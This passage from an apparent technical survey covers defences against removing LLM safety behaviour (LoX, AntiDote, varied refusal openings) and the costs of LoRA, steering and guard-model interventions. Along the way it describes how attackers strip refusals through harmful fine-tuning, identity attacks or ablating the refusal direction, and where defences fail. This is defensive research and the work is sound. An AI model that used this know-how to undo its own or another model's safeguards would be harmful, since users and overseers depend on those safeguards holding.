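Repairs and buffers work only if the provider applies them. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoX* that an attacker who controls the fine-tuning has no reason to restore the safety behaviour they have just removed. A developer who releases weights therefore has to prepare the model to resist fine-tuning before release.

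LoX (low-rank extrapolation) does this by exaggerating what safety training has already done. Let $\Delta W$ be the change that safety training made to a weight matrix $W_{\text{base}}$, and let the columns of $U_k$ be the $k$ strongest output directions of that change. The new weights are

$$W' = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W$$

The method needs no training. Perin and colleagues used the smallest number of directions, $k$, that reproduced the trained model's safety. This was six for a version of Llama 2 7B trained on 65,600 preference examples. They set $\alpha$ to 1.25, which more than doubles the change along those directions.

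The table shows attack success rates after someone fine-tunes this model on different data.

| Later training data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 11% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| Malicious examples | 63% | 9% |
| Attack on the model's identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |

Perin and colleagues explain the gains by mapping the attack success rate for weights near the model's own. The original model's weights were in a narrow safe region, so even harmless training could move them out of it. LoX moved them into a wider safe region, where the same change in weights left the model safe.

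Heavier fine-tuning can still remove the safety behaviour of a model protected with LoX. After longer training at higher learning rates, the most helpful model trained on Dolly had an attack success rate of 33% with LoX and 60% without. LoX gave no benefit when the model was trained on maths at the highest learning rate. It also worked less well on a Llama 2 that had received only 22,500 safety examples, where the identity attack succeeded 81.3% of the time with LoX and 69.3% without. On Mistral 7B, it reduced attack success after Alpaca training by only 3 percentage points. The developer can't simply raise $\alpha$ to compensate, because too much extrapolation makes the model write nonsense.

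Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, train the model against simulated tampering. A second network reads the model's activations on a harmful request and generates a malicious LoRA to attach to it. The model then learns to prefer the safe answer $y^+$ to the harmful answer $y^-$ with that LoRA $a$ in place:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\log p_{\theta+a}(y^+\mid x) - \log p_{\theta+a}(y^-\mid x)\Big)$$

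The attacking network and the defended model train in turns, so the attack keeps adjusting to the defence. Separate training on ordinary tasks, without the malicious LoRA, preserves the model's usefulness. The method resembles latent adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the activations. Generating a LoRA is much quicker than running a full fine-tuning attack at every step, which makes the training practical.

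Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. Between 31.5% and 44.2% of answers were harmful without the defence, compared with 5.1% to 9.8% with it. These rates may be lower than they would be on harmful requests alone, because half of the held-out test data was harmless. An earlier method, Booster, came close, with rates between 8.1% and 13.5%.

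The methods in the table below assume very different attackers. The percentages come from different models, judges and training data, so only the two numbers within each row can be compared with each other.

| Method | Assumed attacker | Later training data | Model | Harmful answers without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | Uploads data to a provider | 5% harmful | Llama 3.2 3B | 60.6% | 40.6% |
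| CSULoRA | Uploads data to a provider | 5% harmful | Llama 3.2 3B | 60.6% | 1.7% |
| Buffering with added refusals | Uploads data to a provider | 10% harmful | Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 8.1% |
| LoX | Controls the fine-tuning | Malicious examples | Llama 2 7B | 63% | 9% |
| AntiDote | Holds the weights, with no limit on method | 20% harmful | Gemma 3 27B | 44.2% | 9.8% |

AntiDote assumes the strongest attacker, but its main test used one mixture of data chosen in advance, the fine-tuning equivalent of a static attack. An attacker with the weights can try other data and settings until something works, without anyone noticing the failed attempts. The defence also helps only if attackers can't get the undefended model. Sanyal and colleagues started from public models such as Gemma 3, so an attacker could download the original instead.

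### Removing refusal from the activations

Someone with the weights can also suppress refusals without training, by removing the refusal direction from the activations as the model runs. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces part of this weakness to training examples in which refusals often start with the same few words. In the last layer, each example pushes the activation towards the output vector of the refusal's first token, so examples with the same first token push in much the same direction.

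The stable rank measures how widely such pushes can spread. For a table that records only the first token of each refusal, it is

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. It is 1 if they all begin alike and 16 if they are divided equally among 16 openings. If half begin with "I", it is only 2, however varied the rest are.

Labunets trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the training refusals from 1 to 16. Training stopped once each version refused about 60% of the questions, so that all versions started from similar refusal rates. In versions trained with more first tokens, activations on refused questions differed from normal ones in more directions, and removing a single direction lowered the refusal rate less.

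Varying the openings of refusals in a training set would be easy. But an attacker could remove several directions. Labunets did not test this, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence. The training method in *Fail-Closed Alignment* addresses the problem more directly, by removing each direction it finds and teaching the model to refuse without it.

The type of training may also affect how easily refusal can be removed. Labunets compared public versions of the same OLMo model from successive stages of training. The base version rarely refused harmful test prompts, but the four later versions refused nearly all of them. Removing the refusal direction weakened refusal less after supervised training than after the later preference and reinforcement learning stages. Since the data also changed between stages, this doesn't show that preference training made refusal easier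 to remove.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, controlled the data more closely. They taught three base models to refuse through full fine-tuning, using ordinary supervised examples, examples that included reasoning, or a preference method called ORPO. ORPO gave the best protection against static jailbreaks. On Gemma 2 9B, these jailbreaks succeeded 3.4% of the time after ORPO and 44.2% after supervised training.

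Their steering experiments mostly pushed towards refusal, so they provide little evidence about removal. The exception was Gemma trained with ORPO, which they steered away from refusal because it refused too many harmless prompts. This lowered over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a marginal increase in successful attacks. Refusals of harmful requests therefore survived moderate steering, but the researchers were trying to reduce over-refusal, not remove the safety behaviour.

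### Whether full fine-tuning lasts longer than LoRA

Safety behaviour trained with full fine-tuning may be no harder to remove than safety behaviour trained with a low-rank update, even though full fine-tuning can change every weight. In the LoX experiments, safety training changed the weights in many directions, but keeping only the six strongest in each matrix brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. The safety effect of a large update can thus depend on a small part of it, and later training might disturb that part as easily as it disturbs a LoRA.

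There is also an argument that a LoRA safety update should last longer. Mou and colleagues found that the update is nearly orthogonal to the model's main directions, so harmless training that stays within those directions might leave the update intact. This too is a prediction, and the orthogonality offers no protection against someone who trains on harmful answers.

Results with LoRA are mixed. AntiDote trains its defence as a rank-16 LoRA, which kept harmful answers below 10% after fine-tuning. But in Sheshadri and colleagues' unlearning experiment, retraining on two examples restored nearly all the knowledge that an ordinary LoRA had suppressed. These methods have such different aims that the results can't show how much the size of the update matters. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same safety data, one with a small update and one with a larger update, until they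 refused equally often. It would then give both the same further training and record how quickly the refusals disappeared.

The attacker's training method also matters. Li, Liu and colleagues failed to plant one kind of hidden behaviour in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters using LoRA and had to use full fine-tuning. Offering customers only LoRA might therefore block some attacks, but it would not protect ordinary refusals. In Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' experiments, a rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices was enough to make Llama comply with most harmful requests.

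## What each intervention costs to train, run and update

A provider can easily replace a safety intervention that is separate from the model, but usually has to run it with every answer. Training the behaviour into the weights avoids this running cost but can make updates more expensive. To see the size of these costs, suppose a model has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, much like Llama 3.1 8B.

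### Parameters and training memory

A steering vector for one layer of this model has 4,096 trained numbers. A soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480. For LoRA, the developer might choose rank 8 and adapt two square matrices in each layer, which gives

$$32 \times 2 \times 8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 4{,}194{,}304$$

trained parameters, or about 0.05% of the model.

A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory for every parameter it trains. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that guide the updates. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, full fine-tuning needs about 128 GB, more than a single 80 GB GPU can hold. LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, needs 16 GB for the frozen model and less than 0.1 GB for the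 added parameters.

Training a soft prompt or a steering vector instead of a LoRA saves almost no memory, because the frozen model takes up nearly all of the 16 GB. These estimates leave out the activations that the software stores during training, which take up more memory as the examples get longer.

### Why small interventions still need large computations

A soft prompt has few parameters, but its effect on the answer passes through every layer. To work out how to change the prompt $t$, the software has to trace the loss $\mathcal{L}$ back through the activations $h_{32}, h_{31}, \dots, h_1$:

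$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{32}}\,\frac{\partial h_{32}}{\partial h_{31}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\,\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial t}$$

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Tracing the loss back through the layers takes about two more, and calculating how each weight should change takes another two. Training soft prompts or small LoRAs skips only the last step for the frozen weights, so it saves about a third of the computation of full fine-tuning. It saves almost 90% of the memory, not counting activations.

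A steering vector takes somewhat less compute to train because the backward pass can stop at the layer where the vector acts. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained a vector for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in about 1.5 minutes, or up to 8 minutes with a preference objective. A difference-of-averages vector needs only forward passes, so any machine that can run the model can compute it.

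Choosing the steering strength can take longer than making the vector. The usual method tries a range of strengths, 14 in one common set-up, and scores hundreds of sampled answers. Bao and colleagues train the strength along with the vector, which removes this search but requires up to 768 more runs beforehand to find good training settings. They estimate that their method takes less work overall after about 55 vectors. This estimate is approximate because it assumes that a training run takes as much work as testing one strength. A developer who needs only one refusal vector would do better to search for the strength.

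A side network, which reads the model's activations and produces its own output, takes much more preparation. Krishna and colleagues spent about a day on eight A100 GPUs training one to generate text, then 15 to 25 hours on safety training. The classifier that switched it on needed another 1.5 to 2 days of initial training on the same hardware, plus a few hours of training on labelled examples.

### Merged and separate adapters

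A merged LoRA adds nothing to the running cost, but merging can fail if the provider has compressed the model by rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) explains that merging changes a compressed weight only if the update is larger than half a rounding step. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, adding 0.03 to a weight of 0.5 gives 0.53, which rounds back to 0.5. A provider that merges a small safety LoRA this way could lose part of it, and would have to test the compressed model to find out.

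Keeping the LoRA separate avoids this problem but slows the model down. In the worked example, it adds only 0.05% to the number of multiplications, but measured delays are far larger. Tran and Yu ran Qwen3 8B for one user at a time with a rank-64 LoRA, using the default settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program. The LoRA increased the response time by 16% with 16-bit model weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights. The percentage rose because using fewer bits made the model itself faster but left the LoRA's delay almost unchanged.

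The delay comes mostly from running many small steps one after another, so lowering the rank does little to reduce it. In a test on one layer, lowering the rank from 64 to 16 cut the time by only 3% to 4%. Adapting fewer matrices should help more.

The serving software also affects speed. The table gives the time per token for the 8-bit model on an H100 GPU. EpiLoRA, Tran and Yu's addition to vLLM, runs part of the adapter's computation at the same time as the model's.

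| Serving software | No adapter | One rank-64 adapter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 4.39 ms | 6.52 ms | 49% |
| SGLang | 5.10 ms | 8.23 ms | 61% |
| TensorRT-LLM | 4.60 ms | 7.50 ms | 63% |
| EpiLoRA | 4.39 ms | 4.92 ms | 12% |

The slowdown is worse when serving many customers with different adapters. On an H200 GPU, vLLM's total output with default settings fell by 29% when all requests used one adapter and by 57% when they used 32 different ones. Merging doesn't solve this, because each merged adapter needs its own copy of the model, which takes up 16 GB in the worked example.

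*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes other complications. Adapters compete for GPU memory with the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, and loading an adapter delays the first word of an answer. The serving software also generally can't reuse a cache computed with one adapter for another. If a gate turns on a safety LoRA partway through a conversation, the provider must therefore either process the whole conversation again or continue from results computed without the LoRA.

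If a customer already has a LoRA, the provider doesn't need to run two adapters. The sum of two LoRAs is a LoRA whose rank is at most the sum of theirs, so the provider can combine the safety adapter with the customer's in advance. In one paper that Kliukovkin reviewed, the researchers combined adapters this way when they compared vLLM with their own system. Because rank has little effect on speed, the safety adapter might add only a small delay.

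Published speed gains are hard to compare. Kliukovkin found that 27 papers used "vLLM" as a baseline but between them ran it in at least five ways, including with merged adapters and with no adapter.

### Running soft prompts and steering

A soft prompt takes up space in the model's context and cache. If the model in the worked example stores keys and values at full width, each extra position takes about 0.5 MB. A five-vector soft prompt then takes 2.6 MB, while a written prompt as long as Lowet and Kurzeja's 7,700-token constitution summary takes about 4 GB. Many newer models store narrower keys and values and need less. A provider can compute a prompt's cache once and share it between users if the same prompt starts every conversation, but not if it comes after the user's message.

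Sharing the cache does not remove all the work, because the model still attends to the prompt whenever it generates a token. Bao and colleagues estimate the extra operations per token as

$$L(4nS + 3HS)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ the width, $H$ the number of attention heads and $S$ the length of the prompt. With 32 heads, five vectors add about 0.02% to the work of generating a token in a short conversation, and 7,700 tokens add about 31%. Replacing a long written prompt with a few trained vectors could therefore save a lot of computation, if the vectors worked as well.

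Adding a steering vector takes at least 4,096 operations per token, out of roughly 13 billion in total. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the time per token for Llama 3.3 70B varied by about 1% between the unsteered model and three kinds of steering. One steered version was faster than the unsteered model, so the difference was measurement noise. The test covered only one conversation at a time.

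A poor implementation can still be slow. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), adding a fixed vector to a robot-control model raised the time for each action from 127 to 159 milliseconds, or about 25%. Another vector-adding method and the more elaborate COAST, which multiplies the activations by a matrix, took almost the same time. The delay came from the software hook that interrupted the model to change its activations, and the arithmetic took negligible time.

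More complex steering can slow a model down. Sparse autoencoders have to translate activations into features and back, which added 5% to 51% to the running time of the text-generating diffusion models in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026). The overhead was 1% for the vision-language model in *Dr. No* (2026), so it varies greatly with the set-up. The method in *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) uses a large second network to compute a vector for each request. This more than tripled the time taken to read the prompt but did not slow down generating the answer.

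Steering also needs access to the activations, which most providers of hosted models do not offer. A developer who can only send text to such a model has to rely on written instructions or the provider's own safety measures.

### Side networks and guard models

Many providers screen requests and answers with a separate guard model. A guard as large as the main model adds about 100% to the computation for the same text. Krishna and colleagues calculated that their side-network classifier added less than 1%, because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. It detected unsafe requests better than an equally large guard on two Qwen models and almost as well on Mistral and Gemma models.

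The measured delay was larger than the calculation suggests, though Krishna and colleagues had not optimised their software for speed. The side network increased the time to process a batch of text from 1.96 to 2.07 seconds, or about 5%. Copying the model's last two layers added 6% to the computation and 7% to the time. A guard model can run alongside the main model on separate hardware, so doubling the computation need not double the user's wait.

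### Updating a defence after new attacks

When someone finds a new kind of jailbreak, the developer needs examples of it paired with safe answers. For SafeEdit, GPT-4 wrote the answers, a classifier looked for unsafe ones, and people corrected them. Full fine-tuning also needs general examples to limit the safety tax. Mou and colleagues tried three sources and five amounts of general data, and found that mixtures that protected abilities better also made the models less safe. A developer might have to repeat this search after every update.

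The three-round experiment, which added new kinds of jailbreak in each round, also compared LoRA refusal training to full fine-tuning with DPO. Neither used general data. The table shows success rates for static jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| After round | Qwen2.5 7B attacks: LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B attacks: full DPO | Llama 3.1 8B attacks: LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B attacks: full DPO | Llama 3.1 8B MMLU: LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B MMLU: full DPO |
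|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 32.6% | 33.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 22.9% | 5.8% | 10.7% | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 21.4% | 1.5% | 8.7% | 53.7% | 44.7% |

LoRA kept improving in the third round, when full DPO gained little and damaged Llama's MMLU score. But the LoRA was trained with refusal training rather than DPO, so the two versions differ in more than how many weights they change. In the single-round tests, refusal training blocked more attacks than DPO with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the training objective could explain much of LoRA's lead. The experiment shows that a developer can update a LoRA several times with little loss of ability, but it doesn't show that full fine-tuning would do worse with the same objective.

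Training in rounds worked less well than training on everything at once, so after each discovery a developer might prefer to train a new LoRA on all the data collected so far. Over three equal rounds, this means processing twice as many examples as training only on each round's new data. The extra compute is small for a dataset of about 4,000 examples.

Retesting can easily cost more than retraining. If a developer ran the 800-try search that Nasr and colleagues used on all 400 text behaviours in HarmBench, the model might have to write 320,000 answers, and another model would have to judge them. The search can stop early when an attack succeeds, so a strong defence needs the most answers to test. Human testing is slower still. Giving three people 30 minutes each on each of 240 behaviours, as Li, Han and colleagues did, takes up to 360 hours of work for one defence. The developer also has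 to check again for over-refusal and lost abilities, however small the update.

### Moving to a new model

Moving an intervention to a new version of the model usually takes more than copying a file. Soft prompts, LoRAs and steering vectors fit only models with matching dimensions, and even then their effects may change because training has altered the activations. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters worked when moved from a base model to its assistant version, but the two models are closely related.

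When the base model is replaced, the developer can often reuse the training requests and answers. Some methods, such as BCT, train a model on its own responses, so the developer would have to generate those again with the new model. A difference-of-averages vector is the quickest to rebuild, though the best layer and strength may have changed. The developer would probably have to repeat a side network's initial training, because it learned to read the old model's activations.

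The table summarises the costs for the worked example. The side-network figures come from models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Trained parameters | Training needs | Running overhead | Ease of update | Adjustable strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | About 128 GB plus activations | None | Hard: retrain and replace a 16 GB model | Only by making another copy |
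| Merged LoRA | 4.2 million | About 16 GB plus activations | None | Moderate: quick to retrain, but replaces the whole model | Only by merging again |
| Separate LoRA | 4.2 million | About 16 GB plus activations | 12% to 63% in tests of one rank-64 adapter on an 8-bit model | Easy: replace an 8 MB file | Yes |
| Soft prompt, five vectors | 20,480 | About 16 GB plus activations from every layer | Five context positions, about 0.02% more computation | Easy: replace a 41 KB file | No simple control |
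| Trained steering vector | 4,096 | About 16 GB plus activations from later layers | Usually negligible, but 25% with one slow implementation | Easy: retrain in minutes, then check the strength | Yes |
| Difference-of-averages vector | None (4,096 computed numbers) | Forward passes only | Same as a trained vector | Easiest: recompute, then check the layer and strength | Yes |
| Side-network classifier | About 25 million | 1.5 to 2 days on eight GPUs, then a few hours | Under 1% more computation, about 5% more time | Easy for the same model, hard for a new one | Yes, by changing its threshold |
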